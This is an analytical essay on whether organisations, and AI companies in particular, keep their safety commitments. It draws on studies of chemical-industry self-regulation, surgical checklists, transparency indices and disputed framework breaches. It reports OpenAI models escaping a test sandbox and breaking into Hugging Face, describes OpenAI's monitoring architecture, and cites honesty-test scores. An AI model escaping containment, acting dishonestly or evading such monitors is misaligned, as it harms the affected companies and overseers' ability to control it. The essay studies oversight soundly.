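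The evidence for all three theories is weaker than their reputation suggests. Vaughan and Snook began with disasters and worked backwards, and Rasmussen drew heavily on accident investigations, so organisations that drifted in the same way but never had an accident are largely missing. The case studies therefore make a good argument for how drift happens, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is. Vaughan herself warns that, in hindsight, people focus on what went wrong and overlook the mistakes that NASA's reforms prevented. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the predicted drift in a computer simulation, which shows that the mechanism is coherent. But the simulation is built from Rasmussen's assumptions, so it can't be used to estimate how common drift is either.

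### Adopting a standard for its reputation

Sometimes practice never comes close to matching the written procedure, although the three theories assume that it once did. In symbolic adoption, an organisation takes on a standard to look responsible but leaves its work largely unchanged. Its managers may sincerely believe that having the policy is the same as carrying it out.

An industry has a particular incentive to do this when the public distrusts it. Nash studied the environmental codes of US trade associations and found that they had emerged only in industries that people saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that one company's failure then hurts all its competitors. Each company benefits if the others behave well, but can save money by doing less itself.

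The chemical industry was in this position in the 1980s. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Its main US trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. The programme contained ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices between them.

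Most of these rules required certain actions but not specific results. Members had to pursue "ongoing reduction" of waste, for example, but decided for themselves how much. King and Lenox observe in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could have satisfied this by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

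Dirty companies may join such a programme to look cleaner, which economists call adverse selection. Companies may also stop trying once they have the benefits of membership, which is called moral hazard. They can do both more easily when outsiders can't tell good members from bad ones.

King and Lenox tested whether this had happened by comparing members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Their data came from a US government register of toxic emissions and covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. About 130 of these firms were members in 1990, and 160 were by 1996. Members were generally large and owned about a third of the facilities.

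The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, since a pound of arsenic is more toxic than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They calculated the expected emissions for a facility of a given size and type, and measured how far each facility's actual emissions were above or below that figure. This let them compare facilities that made different products.

Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to join the programme. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members and possibly more slowly. In the simplest comparison, members fell behind by about 0.045 points a year, a small but statistically significant difference on a scale where the standard deviation between firms was 0.8. When the researchers compared firms with themselves before and after joining or leaving, the estimate still suggested that members improved more slowly, but it was no longer statistically significant.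 This is decent evidence that the programme didn't speed up improvement, but only weak evidence that it slowed members down.

The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. But after 1990, the improvement accelerated mainly among companies outside Responsible Care. Their annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing public attention to the companies that had not joined.

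These are correlations, since companies chose whether to take part. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so appeared to pollute more at the start. The statistical models explained only a small part of the variation in improvement, and they didn't measure other aims of the programme, such as preparing for emergencies.

*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimates that plants in Responsible Care had 15.9 per cent higher toxicity-weighted air emissions than comparable plants outside it, based on data from 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. The study used factors that influenced companies' decisions to join to try to separate the effect of membership from existing differences between members and non-members. Its estimate is closer to a causal one than the earlier study's, but it depends on those factors affecting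 pollution only through membership, which the data can't fully establish.

The programme later became stricter. By October 2002, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, the industry had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. Both studies therefore describe the earlier version, which had little outside checking and most resembles a voluntary AI framework. The AI companies that published frameworks just before the Paris summit also had a clear reputational reason to do so, though the timing doesn't show whether they meant to follow them.

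### What happened when hospitals adopted a surgical checklist

Pollution is only indirect evidence of whether people follow a procedure's daily steps. Surgery offers a more direct test because researchers can watch staff in the operating room and compare what they do with what they report.

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. The items include confirming the patient's identity, checking whether antibiotics have been given and counting the instruments. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared results before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist, and found that deaths fell by almost half.

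*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) studied checklist adoption across a whole health system. It compared three-month periods before and after adoption at 101 hospitals and found no significant change in deaths or complications. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen et al., 2015) reports a randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals. Surgical departments began using the checklist in a random order, so the researchers could separate its effect from other changes over the same period.

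| Study | Operations without / with the checklist | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 3,733 / 3,955 | 1.5% → 0.8% | 11.0% → 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 109,341 / 106,370 | 0.71% → 0.65% | 3.86% → 3.82% |
| Haugen and colleagues | 2,212 / 2,263 | 1.6% → 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% → 11.5% |

The Norwegian trial is the best evidence that the checklist itself can prevent complications, at least in hospitals that introduce it carefully. The other two studies are before-and-after comparisons with no control group, so something else may have changed at the same time. Staff in the eight hospitals also knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful in general.

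One obvious explanation for the Ontario result is that staff recorded the checklist as complete without really using it. The province made hospitals publish their completion rates, which were close to 100 per cent, but the hospitals reported these figures themselves. Urbach and colleagues had no observers in the operating rooms, so they could not tell how well teams had carried out the steps.

Records can overstate how fully staff follow a safety procedure. In *Implementing a Surgical Checklist*, Levy and colleagues (2012) observed 142 operations at a US children's hospital. The hospital's records showed that every team had completed the part of the checklist due before the incision, but none had completed all of it. On average, teams carried out 4 of the 13 items. Nearly all confirmed the patient's name and the procedure and discussed antibiotics, but they did each of the other 11 items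 in fewer than 60 per cent of cases.

That was one hospital, and it doesn't prove that the same thing happened in Ontario. The different outcomes have other plausible explanations. Ontario's patients had a much lower risk of dying to begin with, so there was less to gain. Many of its hospitals may already have been doing the most useful steps. The Ontario study also used administrative records, which can miss complications that dedicated data collectors would find. Its result is also consistent with a modest benefit, since the confidence interval runs from a 20 per cent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 per cent increase. It seems to rule out anything like the near-halving in the eight-hospital study.

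Even in that study, compliance was far from complete. Haynes and colleagues tracked six basic safety measures, and the share of patients who received all of them rose from 34 to 57 per cent. Even after the rise, more than four in ten patients missed at least one measure. The listed steps alone are therefore less likely to explain the fall in deaths. Better teamwork, the attention of researchers or unrelated improvements may have contributed.

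### Conditions that keep people following a procedure

King and Lenox thought voluntary programmes might need sanctions imposed by informed outsiders. They contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US nuclear operators set up to police themselves. The institute inspected its members with the backing of the government's nuclear regulator. Twice it passed its findings to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Other researchers credit this arrangement with making nuclear plants much safer.

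The comparison is suggestive, but the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less economic competition, either of which could have made cooperation easier. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* reports more broadly that successful programmes tend to have pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum in which members can revise the rules. These programmes also differ in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't establish that these features made them successful.

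The forum matters because people will adapt a procedure with or without permission. Proposing changes openly lets other teams find out about them and object. Without that option, people may work around the rule, which is how practical drift starts. This argument follows from Snook's account, though his single case can't show how well such a forum would work.

The children's hospital that Levy and colleagues had observed tried a combination of these measures. It ran safety workshops, let staff help adapt the checklist to their work, and gave teams report cards on their performance. *Multifaceted Interventions Improve Adherence to the Surgical Checklist* (Putnam and colleagues, 2014) found that the share of items carried out rose from 30 to 96 per cent over three rounds of observation. Without a control group, the researchers could not be sure that the measures caused the rise, or which of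 them mattered most. Trained observers also took all the measurements, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would have lasted when staff were not being watched.

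## How far AI companies have kept their commitments

At the children's hospital, observers in the operating room could count the checklist steps that surgical teams skipped. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of an AI company, so researchers have mostly graded what is easier to see from outside.

Some assessments grade how much a company's framework promises and how firmly. Others grade what the company has published about its own work. It is much harder to establish what a company did when a rule applied, and outsiders have pieced this together only in individual cases. A company may ignore a detailed framework, or test its models carefully while publishing almost nothing, so neither kind of grade is a reliable guide to conduct.

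### The promises to the White House

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the White House pledge. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The researchers broke the pledge's eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the pledge's own wording. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

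A company got a point only if it had published enough evidence itself by 31 December 2024. Leaks, journalism and outside analysis didn't count. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question, and the whole team discussed any disagreements. The two had agreed 76 per cent of the time, which is not very high for yes-or-no questions. Wang and colleagues partly blame the pledge, which asks for things like "protecting children" without explaining what would be enough.

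The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies.

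Scores also varied a lot between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks or other marks of origin on audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
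| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

Companies scored highest on watermarking, partly because of how it was scored. Fourteen got full marks, many of them by default because they don't make audio or image models. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84 per cent, which would still be the highest score for any commitment.

The worst result, for weight security, has two values because the paper gives Palantir, a data analytics company, zero in one place and full marks in another. This accounts for the whole difference between the two averages. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

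All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which customers want to know anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because of their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body set up to test advanced models. They were also the only companies to show that their red-teaming covered every type of risk named in the pledge.

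### What a disclosure score can miss

A score of zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept the commitment, though it may have done so. Only one of the eight commitments requires public reporting, so a company could keep the other seven without publishing anything about them.

The weight security score is the one most likely to understate what companies do, because they have a good reason not to publish details that could help someone steal their weights. The low average is therefore weak evidence that the weights were poorly protected, but it does show that the public had little way of knowing whether they were. Security concerns probably don't justify all of the silence, because for each of the three questions, at least one company had published enough to earn the point.

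The signatories all signed nearly the same pledge, even though some largely don't develop models and so had little to protect. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring future commitments to what each company does.

Scores can also be too high, because companies choose what to publish and the researchers could not verify it. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company was doing something else that undermined it. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

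Companies have sometimes judged their own compliance more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Salesforce counted its bug bounty towards the commitment on outside reporting of flaws, but had not specified that the scheme covered its AI systems. Meta said it had met the commitment on information sharing by publicly releasing material about its models, but the researchers gave points only for sharing beyond what was already public.

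Even an accurate score doesn't show whether the pledge changed what a company did. A company that was already red-teaming its models in 2022 could get full marks for continuing to do so. In their study of the chemical industry, King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because a government register recorded both groups' emissions. AI has no equivalent register, and Wang and colleagues had no comparison group of companies that hadn't signed.

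The average of 53 per cent is best read as a measure of how much of the pledge the public could verify at the end of 2024. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories of future pledges publish a report after six months explaining what they did about each commitment. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its promises alongside what it has done about them. This makes the evidence easier to find, but readers still have to rely on the company's account.

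### What the frameworks promise on paper

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the text of the twelve company frameworks. They work for or with SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, and took their standards from older industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Their 65 weighted criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. A framework scored zero on a criterion it didn't mention and 100 per cent if it met the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

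The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8. The scores are low, but the researchers call the standard aspirational. A score of 18 per cent doesn't mean that a company is doing 18 per cent of what safety requires.

The researchers also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best text any of the twelve had written for each criterion. It would get 54 per cent, three times the median. Since that text already exists, companies could probably write better frameworks today.

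| Area | Median | Best of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Governance has the most room for improvement. AI companies could copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have long had. For risk analysis, even the combined framework scores only 39 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the necessary methods, such as a way to set a measurable limit on acceptable risk, may not exist yet.

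On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best text came from outside the five companies that the researchers regard as leading in model capabilities: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Smaller developers may have good ideas that the leaders should adopt. They may also find it easier to write ambitious rules because their models are further from the thresholds at which they would have to act on them. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, came third overall with 24 per cent. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework.

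None of these scores measures whether a company follows its framework or whether the framework is any good. A company can score well for having a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model.

Rankings also depend heavily on what the graders look at. Meta scored 21 per cent, slightly higher than Google DeepMind's 20, because Meta's text was more explicit about how a threat could unfold and about monitoring models after release. AI Lab Watch, which graded a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5.

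A company may find it easier to keep a clean compliance record if its framework is vague or promises little. If it has promised only to "consider" a pause, it can hardly break that promise, but its framework will score badly for its text. Anthropic has the highest text score, so outsiders have had more opportunities to catch it falling short. The researchers graded the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

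### Two indices that track companies over time

A single score can't show whether a company is getting better or worse. Two indices grade many of the same companies repeatedly.

For the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gave seven outside experts evidence on nine companies, collected up to 3 June 2026. The experts graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms. The index therefore covers what companies write and disclose, along with some evidence of what they do, such as reported incidents. The experts decided how much weight to give each of the index's 37 indicators within its area.

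Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. Eight of the nine companies had also been graded in the Winter 2025 edition. Of these, OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai got lower grades than before, Meta got a higher one, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud kept the same grade.

Some of these changes are smaller than they look. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, though one passage in the index still gives it a C+. The Institute had also added indicators for major safety incidents and military use, and one new expert had joined the panel.

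xAI fell from a D to an F, and for the first time it didn't return the Institute's survey. Its silence may have contributed to the lower grade, but the reviewers had other complaints too, including reports that people had used its Grok model to create sexual images of minors.

Disclosure can also count against a company. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing of a model related to its own internal use of it, and it admitted that the testing finished only after broad internal use. The Institute now recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use earlier. Other companies may also have finished testing this late, but they did not disclose enough for reviewers to criticise them for it.

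The other index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers transparency in general, so many of its questions have little to do with catastrophic risk. It scored 13 companies on 100 items, such as where they got their training data, how much computing power they used and what happens after release. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023.

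Much of the fall comes from changes to the index itself. Stanford CRFM's own summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the team rewrote many of the questions and made several harder. The team also added four companies, all of which scored below average: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

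Companies also cooperated less with the researchers, who ask each company to prepare its own transparency report. In 2024, 74 per cent of those contacted agreed, compared with 30 per cent in 2025. Companies that prepare a report tend to score considerably higher.

Nine companies took part in both years, and seven of them scored lower the second time. Mistral lost 37 points, the most of any company. It had stopped preparing its own report, but that can't fully explain the drop, because Anthropic had also stopped and lost only 5 points. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, improved significantly, and IBM's 95 was the highest score in the index's history.

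Four companies have grades from both indices at two different times:

| Company | Transparency, 2024 to 2025 | AI Safety Index, Winter 2025 to Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | down 5 points | C+, unchanged |
| Google / Google DeepMind | down 6 points | C, unchanged |
| OpenAI | down 14 points | C+ to C |
| Meta | down 29 points | D to D+ |

Meta's transparency fell the most of the four, but it was the only one whose safety grade improved. The results can differ because the indices cover different periods and measure different things. In April 2026, after the transparency researchers had finished, Meta published a new version of its framework, which the safety reviewers praised for describing risks in more detail. Neither result shows whether Meta had become more likely to follow its own rules.

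The best evidence that companies are becoming less open is that they have stopped publishing a few facts they used to disclose, a change that a harder questionnaire can't explain. In 2024 AI21 Labs, which develops language models for businesses, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it didn't.

### Anthropic's four shortfalls

Individual cases can show more about companies' conduct than an index does, but they aren't a representative sample. Some come from Anthropic, which published a list of its own shortfalls in October 2024. Most of the rest come from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that looks for broken commitments. It has no reason to list the commitments companies kept, so its cases can't be used to calculate a compliance rate.

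Anthropic reported four shortfalls from its first year under the RSP:

- **Late evaluations.** The policy required a round of evaluations every three months, and the latest one finished three days late. Anthropic said the delay had given its staff time to improve their elicitation, which led to better tests.
- **Different tests.** The policy named some placeholder tasks for testing how well a model could work on its own. Staff replaced them with tasks they considered stronger, without amending the policy. The company said an ambiguity in the text could be read as requiring an amendment.
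- **Missing techniques.** Some tests left out basic elicitation techniques.
- **No proper test of the safety buffer.** In one domain, the evaluations weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin.

Anthropic thought that all four lapses posed minimal risk. The three-day delay is the easiest to prove and probably matters least. If the extra days improved the tests, the delay broke the procedure but served the procedure's purpose better. Omitting the techniques could have done more damage, but an auditor who checked only the dates would have found only the delay.

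For the missing techniques, Anthropic began tracking the gaps systematically. In the other three cases, it changed the policy by extending the interval between evaluations to six months, clarifying the ambiguity about placeholder tasks and dropping the buffer requirement. There were reasonable technical arguments for these changes, but a round of tests finished three days after the old deadline would now be well within the new one.

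Anthropic chose what to include in the list and judged how serious the shortfalls were. Still, it deserves some credit for looking. Ranking companies by the number of breaches they had admitted would put Anthropic below a company that had never checked.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

Gallagher describes the Midas Project's case against OpenAI in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had classified as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend.

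OpenAI says at the start of its safety report for the model that it is "activating associated safeguards". But on page 29, it acknowledges that the measures may not appear to meet the standard in the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the company had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that were also capable of long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without supervision. OpenAI also said it had no robust way to test for this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both examined the wording and concluded it wasn't ambiguous.

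The Midas Project and OpenAI disagree mainly about what the rule required. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI released a model without the safeguards it had promised. If OpenAI is right, it committed no breach, but its framework had a serious weakness because it tied a safeguard to an ability that the company couldn't reliably measure.

OpenAI could have clarified the wording before the release. Once it had a finished model waiting, it stood to gain from the more lenient reading, and there was no independent body to decide which reading was right. The concession on page 29 makes the Midas Project's complaint credible, but it is not an admission that OpenAI broke its rules.

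### Google and Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, on 12 February 2026. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent.

In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google promises to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any for Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google added that it had run further safety tests and that the results supported the launch.

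Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later with a separate model card (similar to a system card). The Midas Project took this to suggest that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor. The timing fits, but this is still an inference in Gallagher's account.

The rule depends on whether performance has risen materially, and a score that more than doubles looks like a material increase whichever model produced it. Google's first answer therefore didn't address the rule's criterion. If its second answer is true, Google may well have complied, because the quoted rule requires evaluations but doesn't mention publishing them. So there is fairly good evidence of a failure to disclose, but only weak evidence that Google skipped the tests.

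### xAI's deadline and its honesty limit

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, the month in which the Seoul deadline fell, but Gallagher describes it as consisting largely of placeholders. A more complete version followed in August, which she counts as six months late. She reports no reply from xAI about the deadline.

Whether xAI missed the deadline depends on whether its draft counts. Zhu's list of frameworks dates xAI's first version to February 2025, which would make it on time. But the signatories had promised to set out thresholds and explain how they would keep risks below them. The draft was mostly placeholders and did little of this, so the Midas Project's view that xAI missed the deadline seems fairer.

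The delay mattered because xAI kept releasing models. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests, which xAI then left out of the August version.

The August version did set a clear limit of 50 per cent on the MASK honesty test. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. The Midas Project objected that coding models often act on their own, which arguably makes dishonesty more dangerous. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit.

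This is the clearest dispute over conduct, because both the rule and the result are numbers. xAI's defence depends entirely on an exception for coding models. Such an exception might be sensible, but a company that wants one should write it into the rule before it has a model that would otherwise break the rule. The limit was lenient, but it gave outsiders something to check within days of its publication.

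Six other signatories had published no framework at all when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment. At least two of them, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had none in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute. These may be the hardest breaches of any AI safety pledge to dispute, since anyone can check whether a company has published a framework.

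### Whether compliance has declined

No published data show compliance getting worse over time within a single AI company. Wang and colleagues scored the White House signatories only once. The four companies in the case studies faced different rules at different times, so comparing Anthropic's late tests in 2024 with OpenAI's missing safeguards in 2026 wouldn't reveal a trend, even if both were clear breaches.

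There is better evidence that some companies have weakened their promises. Two of the twelve companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were grading them, and both lost points on some criteria. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give such experts access to unredacted documents. Google DeepMind replaced a promise to update its safety cases as it learned more from red-teaming with a statement that it "may" update them if it considers this necessary. The researchers note that a company can simplify its public text while improving its internal work, so these changes don't prove that either company became less careful.

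The theories of drift predict that practice will slip while the written rule stays the same. To test this, researchers would need to follow one rule at one company for several years and record whether staff complied each time it applied. This is difficult because companies often revise their rules. Anthropic's three-month testing interval would have been well suited to such a study, since anyone with access to the records could have compared due dates with completion dates, but the company changed the interval after a year.

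Its Risk Reports may eventually provide a similar record, because they are due every three to six months and the public can see when they appear. The first two came out in February and August 2026. That gap of about six months is close to the limit, but two reports are too few to establish a trend.

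## What compliance costs and how it can distort safety work

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report ran to 186 pages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, and the next one is due within six months. Staff who write these reports can't spend the same hours improving a safeguard.

The main burdens of following a safety framework are staff time, computing power, delay or lost usefulness, and attention drawn away from better safety work. Companies have published figures for only some of these, and the best-known figure is easy to misread.

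### Staff time

No AI company seems to have published how many hours its staff spend following its framework. The most detailed description of the work comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its RSP that came out in February 2026. Because he works at the company and is defending his own rewrite, his judgements call for more caution than his descriptions of daily work.

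One of his examples is the effort to stop jailbreaks that would get Claude to help with chemical or biological weapons. After researchers had built the classifiers, other staff had to:

- fit them into the systems that serve customers, and keep them running cheaply as both changed
- deal with complaints from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked
- decide which customers could have exemptions
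- get partners who offer Claude on their own platforms to run the same classifiers

These people worked in different departments, and many had other priorities, so the Responsible Scaling Officer met with them regularly to coordinate the work. Counting only the engineers who built the classifiers would therefore miss much of the effort involved.

Changing a rule takes time as well. Karnofsky started pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before Anthropic published it.

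### Where the 20 per cent figure comes from

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI responded by monitoring its models much more extensively. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described this monitoring as "a fifth of the machine, spent watching the machine".

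OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of it, because the model has to produce attempts to be scored, but adjusting the model's weights afterwards also takes computing power. The 20 per cent is therefore a share of the inference that OpenAI monitors, not of all the computing used in reinforcement learning.

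Monitoring takes about 20 units of computing power for every 100 that OpenAI uses on the inference it monitors. Even if the company did nothing else, monitoring would take up about a sixth of its computing power (20 of every 120 units). If monitored inference made up a quarter of its computing, monitoring would add about 5 per cent to the total. The Next Web points out that OpenAI did not disclose what share it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate the real total.

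In August the monitoring covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. For Astra, it covered all inference with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, that it produces. They pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators, which can alert staff. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

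OpenAI says the cost varies substantially between workloads. This is probably partly because the expensive investigators run only when a detector finds something suspicious.

The 20 per cent was also an early estimate. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was monitoring frontier models in most internal and external settings, so the total cost has probably risen even if the rate has stayed the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview quoted by thezvi that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, but he gave no number.

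### Delay and lost usefulness

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It said the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. In November it said its stricter rules were slowing releases, and it had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards.

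How far such a delay sets a developer back depends on what its competitors are doing. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, reports OpenAI's statement that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models had put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI had paused without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, though it said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

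These figures are in weeks, and neither company has put a price on them. The time can't all be attributed to complying with a framework. OpenAI described its new approach as going beyond its Preparedness Framework, and after the break-in it would have had to secure its systems anyway. The two-week pause didn't necessarily delay a release by two weeks, because OpenAI continued smaller training runs in the meantime.

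A safeguard can also make a product or a workplace less useful. There seems to be no public figure for how much business Anthropic loses when its classifiers block harmless requests. Before adopting one set of security measures, though, the company tried to find out how much productivity it would lose. According to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, it built prototypes of isolated computing environments and ran real workloads in them.

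In May 2026, before finishing this work, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It hasn't published the productivity figures, but the change of plan suggests that a company's first guess about the burden of a safeguard can be too pessimistic.

### Safety work that displaces other safety work

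The isolated environments were part of a programme of long-shot security research. Anthropic had meant to finish its first phase by 15 May, but moved the date to 30 September so that staff could work on a long list of ordinary security improvements. Anthropic thought these improvements would do more for safety than meeting the original deadline. The delay of four and a half months is about as close as anyone has come to measuring the fourth cost.

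OpenAI's new security rules seem to have delayed some safety research too. In August the company still had many workloads to move to more secure environments, and it was moving safety and alignment work first.

Karnofsky thinks the earlier RSP had a similar effect on security at Anthropic. The policy required the company to meet the ASL-3 security standard, and much of the effort went into a few prominent measures against the theft of model weights. One was a limit on how quickly data could leave the company's network, which slows the copying of very large files. He calls this a reasonable bet, but worries that Anthropic neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

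Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required Anthropic to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not cover theft by such insiders, and he believes the company would probably have met that version without limiting outgoing data. The limits were therefore a burdensome measure that was insufficient under the first reading and probably unnecessary under the second. Still, he credits the policy with getting Anthropic to build up its security team's capacity faster.

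### How a deadline can help or distort

Karnofsky's strongest argument for the earlier policy is the work on jailbreaks. He calls the policy a "forcing function", meaning a public commitment that gets people to finish something they would otherwise put off. It worked because everyone at Anthropic knew the leadership had promised strong protection, so anyone whose decision endangered that goal could expect objections. He believes the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something like the RSP.

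Having to explain the safeguards in public also helped. Anthropic wrote a report on how it met ASL-3. When staff later proposed changing a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to justify it in the next update.

But Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. The people who did the jailbreak work might have reduced a larger risk elsewhere, and nobody has made that comparison.

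The policy worked less well at higher levels of capability. Staff generally understood it to require protection against state-backed thieves once models crossed the next thresholds, and Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of that happening within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it by a similar amount. This goal did not create the urgency that ASL-3 had. Staff could attempt ambitious projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope not to need the full protection soon.

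It also put pressure on the people who assessed the models. If they declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, the policy would have called for a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

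His account is good evidence that the pressure existed, since a company has little reason to invent it. It's weaker evidence that removing the consequence was the right solution, because Anthropic could instead have given the decision to someone who would not suffer from a pause.

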